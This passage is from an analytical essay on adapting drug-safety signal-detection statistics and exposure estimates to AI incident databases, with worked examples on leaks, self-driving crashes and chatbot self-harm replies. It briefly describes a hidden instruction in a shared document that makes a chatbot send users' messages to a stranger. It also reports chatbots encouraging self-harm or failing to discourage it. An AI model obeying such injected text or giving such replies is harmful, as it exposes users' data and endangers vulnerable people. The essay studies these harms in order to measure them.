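The information component (IC) compares the number of reports with the number expected if X were an ordinary system. Harm Y makes up 72 of the 2,000 reports, or 3.6%, so 100 reports on X should include about 3.6 of them. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of observed over expected, so 0 means exactly as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many and 2 means four times as many. In the simple form that Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, print, it is log2(12 / 3.6), or 1.7. A common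 version adds half a report to both numbers:

IC = log2[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)] = log2(12.5 / 4.1) = 1.6

### Why Bayesian methods shrink small counts

The extra halves hardly matter for System X, but they matter a great deal when reports are few. Suppose an obscure system has one report of some harm, based on a single newspaper story, against an expected 0.02. That is 50 times as many reports as expected. Another system has 100 reports of the harm against an expected 2, which is also 50 times as many, but no single story could produce that result.

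A Bayesian method starts with an assumption and updates it with data. The IC starts with the assumption that a system is ordinary, and adding half a report to both the observed and expected counts gives that assumption a little weight. This lowers the IC from 5.6 to 1.5 for the obscure system, but only from 5.6 to 5.3 for the system with 100 reports. This pull towards the ordinary value is called shrinkage. The two systems differ even more at the lower end of the IC's 95% interval, which is about −2.3 for the obscure system and 5.0 for the other.

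Another Bayesian method, the Multi-item Gamma Poisson Shrinker (MGPS), estimates from the whole database how strongly to shrink each ratio.

Shrinkage protects against chance but not bias, and the 42 autism reports would produce a high IC with or without it. Shrinkage can also delay a true warning. If the single newspaper story describes a real and serious fault, the IC will stay low until more reports arrive, so someone still needs to read rare and severe cases one by one.

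### Thresholds and where they come from

A program that calculates a ratio for every pair of system and harm needs a rule for deciding which pairs a person should examine. Cutroneo and colleagues list the usual ones:

- a PRR of at least 2, a chi-square of at least 4 and at least three reports
- a PRR or ROR whose 95% confidence interval lies wholly above 1, with at least three reports (some analysts require five)
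- an IC whose 95% interval lies wholly above 0
- an MGPS ratio whose 90% interval starts at 2 or higher

Chi-square measures how far the table differs from what chance would tend to produce. *Osilodrostat Safety Profile*, a study of a drug for a hormone disorder, credits the rule combining chi-square with the PRR to Evans, who published it with two colleagues in 2001. The European Medicines Agency applied the confidence-interval rule to its own database in *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010).

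None of these thresholds marks a natural boundary between safe and unsafe. A chi-square of 4 is just above 3.84, the value that chance exceeds one time in 20, and a PRR of 2 is a round number. PROTECT, a large European research project, compared the methods. Its advice, as summarised in *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, was to choose whichever measure is easiest to use and interpret, and to set the threshold by weighing early detection against the staff time spent on false alarms.

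When a number passes a threshold, Cutroneo and colleagues call it a "signal of disproportionate reporting". It becomes a signal in the full sense only after someone has read the reports and found the link new and believable.

### Eight demonstrations among the twelve reports

System X passes all the usual tests for PRR, ROR and IC. An analyst then reads the 12 records and finds that eight are demonstrations, in which researchers extracted messages from accounts they had created. Only four users of X suffered a leak. Removing the demonstrations changes the top row of the table to 4 and 88.

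| Measure | All 12 reports (95% interval) | Without the 8 demonstrations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) | 1.4 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| Chi-square | 18.9 | 0.1 |
| ROR | 4.2 (2.2 to 8.1) | 1.4 (0.5 to 3.9) |
| IC | 1.6 (0.7 to 2.3) | 0.4 (−1.4 to 1.5) |

The signal disappears by every measure. Without reading the records, the analyst would have reported that X leaks messages unusually often, when the database mainly shows that researchers had tested X for leaks.

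VigiBase had 886 reports linking the cancer drug docetaxel to anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, against an expected 101. Fusaroli and colleagues noticed that 95% of the 886 listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss, pain and emotional distress, a combination that appeared only six other times in the database. These reports probably came from a single lawsuit. After removing every report with that combination, the researchers counted 67 reports against an expected 97. Reports from eight laboratories that repeat one published attack form the same kind of cluster, which the statistics count as eight independent observations.

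The worked example assumes that the other 1,988 records contain no demonstrations, which is unlikely in a real database. Suppose 30 of the 60 reports of harm Y on other systems are demonstrations too. Removing them lowers the background share and raises the PRR for X from 1.4 to 2.7, with a confidence interval that starts just below 1. An analyst who removes demonstrations only from the reports on the suspected product will therefore make that product look better than it is. The outcome field described earlier lets the analyst apply the same filter to the whole database before calculating anything.

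### When removing demonstrations hides a warning

Removing the demonstrations can also be a mistake. Suppose all eight used the same trick, a hidden instruction in a shared document that makes the chatbot send the user's messages to a stranger. A victim would probably never notice. The four known leaks might then be a small fraction of the true number, and the eight tests would be the best available evidence of a problem. An analyst who deletes them sees an unremarkable PRR of 1.4 and does not investigate the product further.

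Drug safety analysts can find a signal even when a reaction is reported less often than expected. The asthma drug montelukast has 31 reports of photosensitivity, an abnormal skin reaction to light, where 37 would be expected. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre nevertheless identified a signal in 2009 from 16 detailed cases in eight countries. In four of them, the reaction went away when the patient stopped the drug, and in two of those four it came back when the patient resumed it. Fusaroli and colleagues conclude that analysts should never dismiss a signal only because the ratio of observed to expected reports is low.

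A sensible solution is to run parallel analyses under rules fixed beforehand. The main analysis uses only realized harms. A second adds near misses, which also involve real people and real use. Demonstrations go in a separate list that a person reads for new mechanisms. A PRR for that list would be much less useful, because it would mostly measure which products and weaknesses researchers find interesting.

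| Signal among harms | Repeated demonstrations | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Read and grade the cases, then look for data on how many people used the system |
| Yes | No | Read the cases and check for a lawsuit, a news story or an unusual group of users |
| No | Yes | Search for unnoticed harm, for example in the developer's logs, and repeat the analysis later |
| No | No | Continue routine screening, without treating the result as evidence of safety |

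System X belongs in the third row. The analyst has good reason to ask X's developer whether the hidden instruction has ever worked on a real user, but should not claim that X leaks more than other systems.

Some evidence suggests that collecting a wider range of reports need not ruin the main analysis. After EU law began to require companies to report non-serious drug reactions, Candore and Monzon found that EMA's screening detected slightly more known reactions, and that the proportion of statistical signals matching known reactions did not change. Including near misses in a collection of AI incident reports may have a similar effect. The result is weak evidence about including demonstrations, because even a mild rash is something that happened to a patient.

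### What such a ratio cannot show

A PRR compares shares of reports, so a PRR of 3.8 does not mean that users of X are 3.8 times as likely to suffer a leak. The table does not count users, and the ratio would be the same whether X had a thousand or a billion. It would also stay the same if X became twice as dangerous in every respect, because leaks would go from 12 of 100 reports to 24 of 200, which is still 12%. A product that causes every kind of harm unusually often can therefore have a PRR of about 1 for each.

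A ratio can even rise when a product improves. Suppose the developer of X prevents half of the 88 other harms and does nothing about leaks. Leaks now make up 12 of 56 reports, and the PRR rises from 3.8 to 6.8, although the product hurts fewer people.

For the same reason, the ratio can't be used to rank products. A rival with a PRR of 2 for leaks may still leak more often than X, because reports of its many other faults can make leaks a smaller share of its total. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against comparing drugs this way, and add that such a comparison would need equal overall reporting rates and no differences in reporting patterns. Studies that compared disproportionality with relative risks from epidemiological research found only weak to moderate correlation.

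A high ratio also does not establish causation, as the autism reports illustrate, so the individual cases still need causality grades. Many authors ignore these limits. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 100 randomly selected disproportionality studies, many of which overstated causal links, handled biases poorly, or used the results to compare drugs or give clinical advice. The problem was especially noticeable in the abstracts, which are the part journalists are most likely to read.

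### Masking by a famous product

Many reports of a harm from one product can hide the same harm in other products. Statins, a group of cholesterol drugs, are a known cause of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, and account for 43% of reports of it in VigiBase. Those reports raise the background rate so much that the antidepressant venlafaxine showed no excess until 2010. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin reports of rhabdomyolysis, a signal for venlafaxine appeared in data from 2003.

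AI databases are probably prone to masking, because a few famous chatbots attract so much coverage. In an invented example, a small companion app has 40 reports, of which six (15%) concern self-harm. The other systems have 1,960 reports, of which 318 (16%) concern self-harm, so the app's PRR is 0.9. One famous chatbot accounts for 700 of those 1,960 reports, including 280 about self-harm. Without that chatbot, 38 of the remaining 1,260 reports (3%) concern self-harm, and the app's PRR rises to 5.0.

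Demonstrations can also cause the opposite problem, which Fusaroli and colleagues call background dilution. With the eight tests removed, System X has a PRR of 1.4. If someone then imports 2,000 published attacks on other systems, none of which concerns leaks, the background share of leaks falls from 3.2% to 1.5% and the PRR for X doubles to 2.8. The lower bound of the confidence interval is then 1.05, so X meets EMA's rule although nobody has reported anything new about it.

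An analyst can check for both problems by repeating the calculation without the most-reported product and without any large imported batch. If the result changes a lot, the analyst should publish both versions.

### Confounding by type of user

Some products have many reports of a harm because of who uses them. In VigiBase, insulin has more reports of ischaemic stroke than expected (167 against 114), but diabetes itself raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that list diabetes as the reason for treatment, insulin has fewer stroke reports than expected (81 against 166).

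Age could have the same effect on an AI product. The example below uses invented numbers for a companion app that is popular with teenagers.

| Users in the reports | Companion app: self-harm / all reports | Other systems: self-harm / all reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 30 / 150 | 40 / 200 | 1.0 |
| Adults | 1 / 50 | 36 / 1,800 | 1.0 |
| Everyone | 31 / 200 | 76 / 2,000 | 4.1 |

The overall ratio of 4.1 comes entirely from the age of the app's users. A voice-cloning tool popular with fraudsters could similarly have a high ratio for fraud, whatever its safeguards.

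Splitting the reports into groups only partly solves the problem. News stories often omit a user's age or medical history, so the group with "no known illness" will include people who were ill. A narrow comparison can also bring masking back. Tisagenlecleucel, a leukaemia treatment, had 70 reports of anaemia against an expected 23. Among leukaemia patients alone, it had 33 against an expected 36, but many of the other drugs in that group were also linked to anaemia. Similarly, if most of the teenagers in the invented background were using other companion apps with the same fault, a PRR of 1.0 would not show that any of the apps was safe.

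Whether a signal appears also depends on how the harm is defined. Tisagenlecleucel had three reports under the single term "respiratory tract infection", about as many as expected. When the researchers included related terms such as pneumonia, it had 109 reports against an expected 83. An analyst who files "suicide", "self-harm" and "encouraged an eating disorder" separately may miss a pattern that a broader category would reveal. A category that is too broad can also hide a pattern, so it helps to choose two or three definitions in advance and publish the result for each.

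### Many comparisons

A program that screens 200 AI systems for 50 kinds of harm makes 10,000 comparisons, one for each pair of system and harm. Even if no system differed from any other, the confidence-interval rule would flag about 250 pairs by chance if every pair had plenty of reports. In practice the number would be lower, because most pairs would have fewer than three reports. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug-safety studies, most of which did not deal adequately with the problem of multiple comparisons.

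A common response is to require several methods to agree. *Cardiac arrhythmias associated with S1PRMs*, a 2026 study of a group of immune drugs, counted a signal only if it passed the thresholds for PRR, ROR, MGPS and a Bayesian form of the IC. This is stricter than using any one of them, but all four are calculated from the same four counts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and a cluster of eight demonstrations can pass all four thresholds.

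The Bonferroni correction deals with chance more directly by dividing the permitted error by the number of comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons and a permitted error of 5%, the threshold for each pair would be 0.0005%. That threshold makes sense for an official warning but is probably too strict for deciding which records a person should read.

### Tests against known drug reactions

In a validation study, the EMA tested whether the PRR would have revealed real problems before its staff found them. Between September 2003 and March 2007, regulators added 532 reactions to the official information on 191 products, and the EMA classed 405 of these reactions as medically important. The agency then applied the PRR retrospectively to the reports in its database.

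| Result for the 405 important reactions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PRR found the reaction before the usual methods | 217 | 53.6% |
| PRR found it later | 79 | 19.6% |
| PRR did not find it during the study | 109 | 26.9% |

The PRR therefore detected 73% of the reactions at some point. Its early detections were early by an average of 2.45 years, which for a dangerous drug could spare many patients. But using it meant assessing 1,561 statistical signals, or 7.2 for each reaction found early. EMA concluded that the PRR should supplement the established methods, not replace them.

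These figures probably overstate the method's performance a little. The average lead of 2.45 years excludes the 188 reactions that the PRR detected late or missed. The test also covers only reactions that regulators eventually accepted, and does not measure harms that every method overlooked.

Nobody could repeat this test on AI incidents today, because there is no official list of known harms for each AI system. It would be useful to build a small one, which could include harms that a court, a regulator or the developer has confirmed, with the date of confirmation. Researchers could then check whether a PRR based on reports from before that date would have flagged the harm.

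### Whether AI databases are large enough

Drug regulators work with collections of millions of reports. Fusaroli and colleagues analysed about 40 million reports from VigiBase, after excluding suspected duplicates and some foreign reports. The FDA received over two million reports in 2025, according to *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026).

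*Disproportionality Analysis for Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection in Small Databases or Subsets* (2020) investigated how small a database can be for disproportionality analysis. The researchers took subsets of VigiBase and shuffled each one to remove any real link between drugs and reactions. In large subsets, the IC flagged about a tenth as many pairs in the shuffled data as in the original. The researchers recommend at least 500 reports for a national database and 5,000 for other databases. These minimums are meant to prevent false alarms, and the researchers expected small databases to miss many true signals.

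The AIID has roughly 1,700 incident numbers, well below the minimum of 5,000. Its 6,173 reports exceed that minimum, but incidents are the right unit to count. The OECD's monitor is much larger, but it includes hazards and some duplicates. Limits like the 5,000 minimum come from drug reports, so they are only a rough guide for AI.

The small number of reports on each system is a tighter constraint. Suppose a product has 10 of the AIID's incidents, and some harm makes up 3% of the database. Even if that harm were three times as common among the product's incidents, the chance of seeing the three cases that most rules require would be only about 5%. Mengesha and colleagues describe news-based databases as broad but sparse on any specific topic, while this method needs many reports on the same system.

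### Unstable names and editorial selection

A disproportionality table requires a fixed product in its top row. Many AI incident records name only a company, or say that someone used "AI" to make a fake video. Even when a record names a chatbot, the model behind that name may have changed several times.

Splitting reports by version leaves few in each group. Suppose the original 100 reports on System X divide evenly among four versions, each with 3 leaks among 25 reports. Compared with the other systems, each version still has a PRR of 3.8. It passes EMA's rule because there are three reports and the confidence interval starts at 1.3. But it fails the other rules because its chi-square is 3.6, just below the threshold of 4, and the lower end of its IC interval is −0.6. Combining the versions keeps the group larger but can hide a fault that only the newest version has. An analyst can begin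 with the product name and divide the reports only if the cases suggest that a particular update mattered.

Editors' searches also affect the counts in the table. If the AIID's editors spend a month looking for deepfake scams, scams will become a larger share of the reports on the tools involved. This would raise the PRR just as a change in the software would. If the database records the channel for each incident, an analyst can exclude the incidents the editors found themselves and check whether the signal remains.

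Together, these problems make routine screening by product hard to justify for today's public AI databases. Broader comparisons are more promising, such as whether self-harm makes up a larger share of incidents for companion apps than for general assistants. For small collections, the notes to Drug Safety Matters, a podcast from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, point to a guidebook that relies on qualitative methods and manual case review. A small team could realistically read 1,700 incidents, though not 40 million drug reports.

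### Applications to AI so far

Few studies seem to have applied signal detection methods to AI, and apparently no published study calculates a PRR, ROR or IC from an AI incident database, although a small or very recent one could exist.

Medical devices that use AI would be the natural place to start, because the FDA already collects reports on devices in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* linked 823 such devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. The vast majority of the reports came from two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and an app that measures blood glucose. Comparing one device with all the others therefore largely means comparing it with those two products. A program that reads chest scans would have a high ratio for missed tumours simply because neither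 product is used to detect tumours.

Finding the relevant reports is also laborious. For *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, researchers had to search MAUDE by manufacturer and device name, then sort the results using standard problem codes. One code covers both ordinary software and AI systems, so a frozen screen and a wrong diagnosis by the model may end up in the same category.

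The method has also been used outside drug safety. Kelly, Stanford and colleagues (2026), in *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing*, applied signal detection to pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. *Facial Skincare Adverse Event Atlas and Safety Signals From openFDA Cosmetic Reports* applied disproportionality to skincare products. For five of its main signals, the study checked how many of the reports came from a single product name or from the top five product names. Analysts of AI incidents could easily use the same check to see whether a signal for "companion apps" comes mostly from one app.

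*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), the closest work on AI, proposes a way to find which groups of users a system harms, rather than which system is worst. People report their bad experiences with one system, such as a lender's software, to a database. The method compares each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who used the system. It repeats this comparison as each report arrives and corrects for the number of groups.

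Suppose patients with a strong accent make up 10% of a hospital's AI-scribe appointments but 25% of the complaints about false notes. They are overrepresented by a factor of 2.5. If they file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per error as patients overall, their risk of an error is at least 2.5 / 1.25, or twice the average. The hospital needs a defensible assumption about how much more readily these patients complain, but it doesn't need to know how many errors went unreported.

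Dai and colleagues tested the idea on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Among 29 groups defined by age and sex, the method flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the test version and threshold. The earliest alarm would have come on 22 February 2021. The researchers knew which reaction to look for, so this was easier than finding an unknown problem. They also tested the method on mortgage decisions. They expressly exclude catalogues of notable accidents such as the AIID, because those don't collect individual experiences with one known system.

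A hospital, a lender or a large AI company could run such a database now, since it knows who its users are and which version each of them used, information that public incident databases lack.

### What to publish with a ratio

Disproportionality is so easy to calculate from public data that weak studies have multiplied, and according to the notes to Drug Safety Matters, some journals have banned papers based on drug-safety databases. A guideline called READUS-PV sets out what such a study should report, but not how to carry out the analysis. According to *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, 34 experts agreed on 14 items for the article and four for its abstract. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* objects that nobody has yet shown that the guideline reduces false positives.

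It is still a good starting point for AI, where readers are even less able to guess what the analyst did. An AI study should give all four counts as well as the ratio, the date of the data, and whether it counted incidents or reports. It should also explain how the analyst grouped product versions, how many pairs of system and harm were tested, and how the result changes when the most reported product is left out. Above all, it should give the ratio with and without demonstrations. For System X, the ratios of 3.8 with demonstrations and 1.4 without them would show readers that most of the evidence came from tests.

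## Estimating rates and trends when exposure is uncertain

Disproportionality analysis doesn't account for how much people use a product, so it can't show whether a harm is becoming more common. To find that out, an analyst needs the exposure, which is the number of miles, conversations, decisions or people for which the harm could have occurred. Nobody publishes that number for most AI harms, so analysts have to estimate it.

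### Three factors behind every count

The expected number of reports depends on three factors:

expected reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × probability of reporting

Suppose AI scribes transcribe 10 million appointments in a year and add a harmful false statement to 1 in 1,000 of the notes. If 1% of those errors are reported to a database, it should receive 10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 100 reports. The next year it receives 200. Each row after the first in this table would explain the increase.

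| Explanation | Appointments | Harmful errors per 1,000 | Probability of reporting | Harmful errors | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 1 | 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| More use | 20 million | 1 | 1% | 20,000 | 200 |
| Worse software | 10 million | 2 | 1% | 20,000 | 200 |
| More reporting | 10 million | 1 | 2% | 10,000 | 200 |
| Much more use of better software | 40 million | 0.5 | 1% | 20,000 | 200 |

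An analyst can't distinguish between these explanations from the count alone, even though the number of harmful errors stays the same in one and the software improves in another. The probability of reporting accounts for every step at which a harm might fail to reach the database. Demonstrations add to the count without any real-world exposure, so an analyst should remove them before using the formula.

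Dividing the reports by exposure removes only one of the three factors. If scribes transcribed 20 million appointments in the second year, the rate is 10 reports per million appointments in both years. The software may be as safe as before, or it may be twice as harmful while people report half as large a share of its errors.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that exposure is part of an evaluation's question, not a correction to make afterwards. It also notes that severe crashes are so rare that proving a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Even a perfectly measured denominator may therefore be too small. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that none of the registry's counts estimates how common failures are or how risky a vendor is, because they depend on who publishes.

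### News reports against mandatory crash reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check a news-based database against better data. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and their autonomous mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the collision reports with self-driving incidents in the AIID.

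The researchers compared the two sources over 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74 months, so one of these figures must be wrong. The AIID recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means none. Because news often appears later than a collision report, the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months, but the highest correlation was only 0.199 and was not statistically significant.

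Abraham and colleagues also assigned each month in each series to one of six phases adapted from epidemic monitoring, such as "rapid expansion". The phase depended on how high the monthly count was and whether it was rising. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, while chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa, as in the earlier comparisons of coders, the agreement almost disappears:

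kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The AIID was therefore almost useless for identifying the DMV's phases.

The method made some of this disagreement inevitable. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in the phase "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV series never entered that phase, because California had at least one collision every month, so at most 39 months (46%) could have matched. Thirteen did, compared with about 8 expected by chance. The AIID series also included incidents outside California and incidents with Tesla cars under human supervision, which probably have no counterpart in the DMV's reports.

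The suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise is more convincing evidence of the problem. Cruise stopped operating in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In the DMV's records, its collisions fell from 6 to 8 a month to almost none. In the AIID, self-driving incidents rose slightly over the next six months, and Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to heavy news coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but an analyst using only the AIID would have seen no sign that Cruise's collisions had nearly stopped.

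The researchers then divided AIID incidents by the miles driven in California. From December 2020 to November 2024, there were 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly rate tended to fall, but if the true rate had been flat, chance would have produced a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time (p = 0.274). Abraham and colleagues suggest that growing use, not growing risk, explains the number of incidents. That may be right, but the data also fit a flat rate. Journalists may also have covered a smaller share of incidents as the cars became familiar.

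A similar calculation with mandatory crash reports gives a clearer result. Mengesha and colleagues used crashes that companies must report to the US road-safety regulator, most of which involved only property damage. These crashes nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But the researchers estimated that self-driving cars covered 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles.

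The 2025 mileage is the weakest part of that calculation. Mengesha and colleagues scaled it up from Waymo's mileage alone, using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles using the 49% estimate and about 7.5 using the 68% estimate. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the trend is downward with either estimate.

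### Deepfakes and a poor measure of use

Abraham and colleagues also analysed 296 deepfake incidents recorded in the AIID between March 2017 and September 2025. Because nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, they instead counted the "stars", or likes, that eight deepfake tools had received on the code-sharing site GitHub. They gave older stars less weight and also adjusted for the number of Google searches for "deepfake". They concluded that the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed higher, and they called the period since then "endemic".

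Stars are a weak proxy for exposure because they measure interest in a tool rather than use of it. One person can make thousands of fakes, and a commercial service that keeps its code private has no stars. The choice of proxy also affects the result. From February to September 2025, the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period, but the adjusted risk was close to its historical average because the star-based measure had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had really returned to normal or the denominator had grown faster than the incidents.

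The evidence supports a lasting rise in reported deepfake incidents but provides little information about harm per deepfake. Readers may not notice the difference. Abraham and colleagues describe how a post on the AIID's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

### A precise question about chatbots and self-harm

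Mengesha and colleagues first specify what they want to count, using questions of the form "Among [subjects] that [opportunity], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?" The subjects and the opportunity define the exposure, and the risk event defines the harm.

In their main example, the researchers consider conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They compare how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 had the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or acts, or failing to discourage them. A question about teenagers, or about deaths, would need different figures for both exposure and harm.

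They then sort the available evidence into four tiers.

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the number directly from an authoritative source | Mandatory crash reports |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | A company's percentages multiplied by estimates of its users |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | A panel's estimate of unreported cases |
| 4 | Decline to estimate | No useful data, and experts who cannot agree |

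The weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure, determines confidence in the result, so a precise count of harms doesn't help much if exposure is a guess.

The incident databases contained very few usable cases once the safety tests, duplicates and general accounts mentioned earlier were set aside.

| Database count | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, all matches | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
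| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| AIM, all matches | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times |
| AIM, individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

None of these increases is a reliable trend. The researchers' software is meant to withhold a result if either year has fewer than three matches, and the AIID had only two for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues still mention that the changes in the databases are in the same direction as their main estimate. This agreement is weak support, especially since one of the AIID's general accounts repeats figures from OpenAI, whose data also underlie the main estimate.

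### From user numbers to bad replies

With no Tier 1 source available, the researchers combined partial sources in four steps:

1. They estimated how many people in the US used any chatbot each week, based on ChatGPT's worldwide users, the 18% of them in the US and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. The total rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied this by 0.15%. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that is the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
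3. They added up the results for each year, which gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. They multiplied the conversations by the share with a bad reply, again based on OpenAI's data. They assumed 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 times |
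| "Harm": conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Bad replies per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 times |

By this estimate, the number of conversations with a bad reply rose by two-thirds, while their share of all conversations fell by 44%. A reader who saw only the total would think that chatbots had become more dangerous to each user.

But the rate of 0.60 in 2024 is the 60% the researchers assumed in step 4. The 0.33 for 2025 is an average of their three assumed rates, weighted by how much people used chatbots in each part of the year. The downward trend therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's figures for bad replies.

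This estimate also counts a bad reply as the harm, whether or not it led to an injury. Some people may have ignored the reply or received help elsewhere, while others may have come to serious harm. In the AI record described earlier, most of these conversations would have an unknown outcome, and grading causality would require much more information about each person. It would therefore be wrong to report that chatbots injured 4 million people in the US in 2025.

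Injuries may not fall as much as bad replies do. If a chatbot improves in short conversations but still fails in long ones with its most vulnerable users, bad replies could fall sharply while injuries hardly change.

### Testing the assumptions taken from OpenAI

The response rates come from tests for which OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, and OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably too high. If the true rates were always a tenth of those in the tests, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, but the relative fall from one year to the next would be the same.

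The size of the improvement is more uncertain. The drop from 20% to 8% has some support, because OpenAI estimated that its latest changes had led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in real conversations. But OpenAI's post gives no such estimate for the earlier drop from 60% to 20%, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

In a separate test on difficult conversations, clinicians found that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. Applying that reduction to the original 60% would give a rate of about 29%. If that rate held from August to December 2025, the average for the year would be about 0.43 instead of 0.33. Clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, so even this figure depends on who rates the replies.

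Other companies' chatbots may not have improved as much as ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues note that companion apps such as Character.AI are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with users. The table below shows the 2025 rate recalculated under different assumptions. These rough calculations assume that use grew steadily through the year and that other chatbots accounted for about a third of use.

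| Assumption for 2025 | Bad replies per conversation | Conversations with a bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.33 | 4 million |
| Smaller improvement, based on the clinicians' ratings | 0.43 | 5.1 million |
| Original improvement, but only in ChatGPT | 0.43 | 5.1 million |
| Smaller improvement, and only in ChatGPT | 0.49 | 5.9 million |

The rate falls from 0.60 in every row, but the size of the fall varies from 18% to 44%. The trend could still reverse if other chatbots became much worse or if people moved to less safe ones.

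OpenAI's figure of 0.15% covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the researchers' question also includes people who seek support for less specific thoughts. OpenAI called the figure an initial estimate in October 2025, but the researchers applied it to every month of both years and to every chatbot. If the true share in 2024 was 0.10%, exposure grew 4.5-fold instead of threefold. The rate of bad replies within either year would not change, because the same error affects the conversations and the bad replies equally.

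The estimate of 243 million weekly US users is also suspiciously high, because it is close to the 249 million US adults who Mengesha and colleagues say use the internet at all. The method probably counts people more than once if they use several chatbots.

The same rates can't be assumed to apply in 2026. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes further changes meant to help ChatGPT notice risks that emerge over time. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its future measurements might not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

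### Classifying the trend

Mengesha and colleagues combine the trends in exposure and in harm per exposure into one of four classes, or call the result unclassifiable.

| Class | Harm per exposure | Exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent investigation and possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Falling | Rising | Continued close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Rising | Falling | Measures for the people still affected |
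| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue the current approach |
| Unclassifiable | Too uncertain or almost flat in either column | | Collect better data |

The self-harm case is classed as "Mitigating". The name is easy to misread, because total harm can still increase, as it did here. The class also does not measure the scale of the problem, so it should always appear with the underlying estimates.

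The researchers give each estimate an uncertainty factor, using 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. A factor of 2 means that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and double the estimate. For harm in 2025, that range is 2 million to 8 million conversations with a bad reply. They then draw random values from these distributions many times and classify each result, treating a change of less than about 5% as flat.

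The published result is 58.6% Mitigating, 31.6% Unclassifiable and 9.8% Escalating. These percentages are adjusted shares of random draws. With the same inputs, about 82% of the draws are Mitigating, 14% are Escalating and 4% are too flat to classify. Mengesha and colleagues reduce the first two numbers according to how much the draws disagree about the direction of the trend, and add the difference to Unclassifiable. The adjustment is cautious, but a reader could easily take 58.6% as the chance that chatbots became safer per conversation, when the model's figure for that is about 82%.

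The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently. This is a mistake because the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the rate of bad replies, so an overestimate of users would raise both numbers. Drawing the rate of bad replies directly would be better. With an uncertainty factor of 2 for each year's rate, the same procedure would give about 68% for Mitigating, and with a factor of 3 it would give about 42%. The factor is a matter of judgement, so 58.6% is more precise than the method can support.

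The result for self-driving cars is firmer. The researchers used a factor of only 1.1 for the crash reports and obtained 91% for Mitigating.

### When biases cancel

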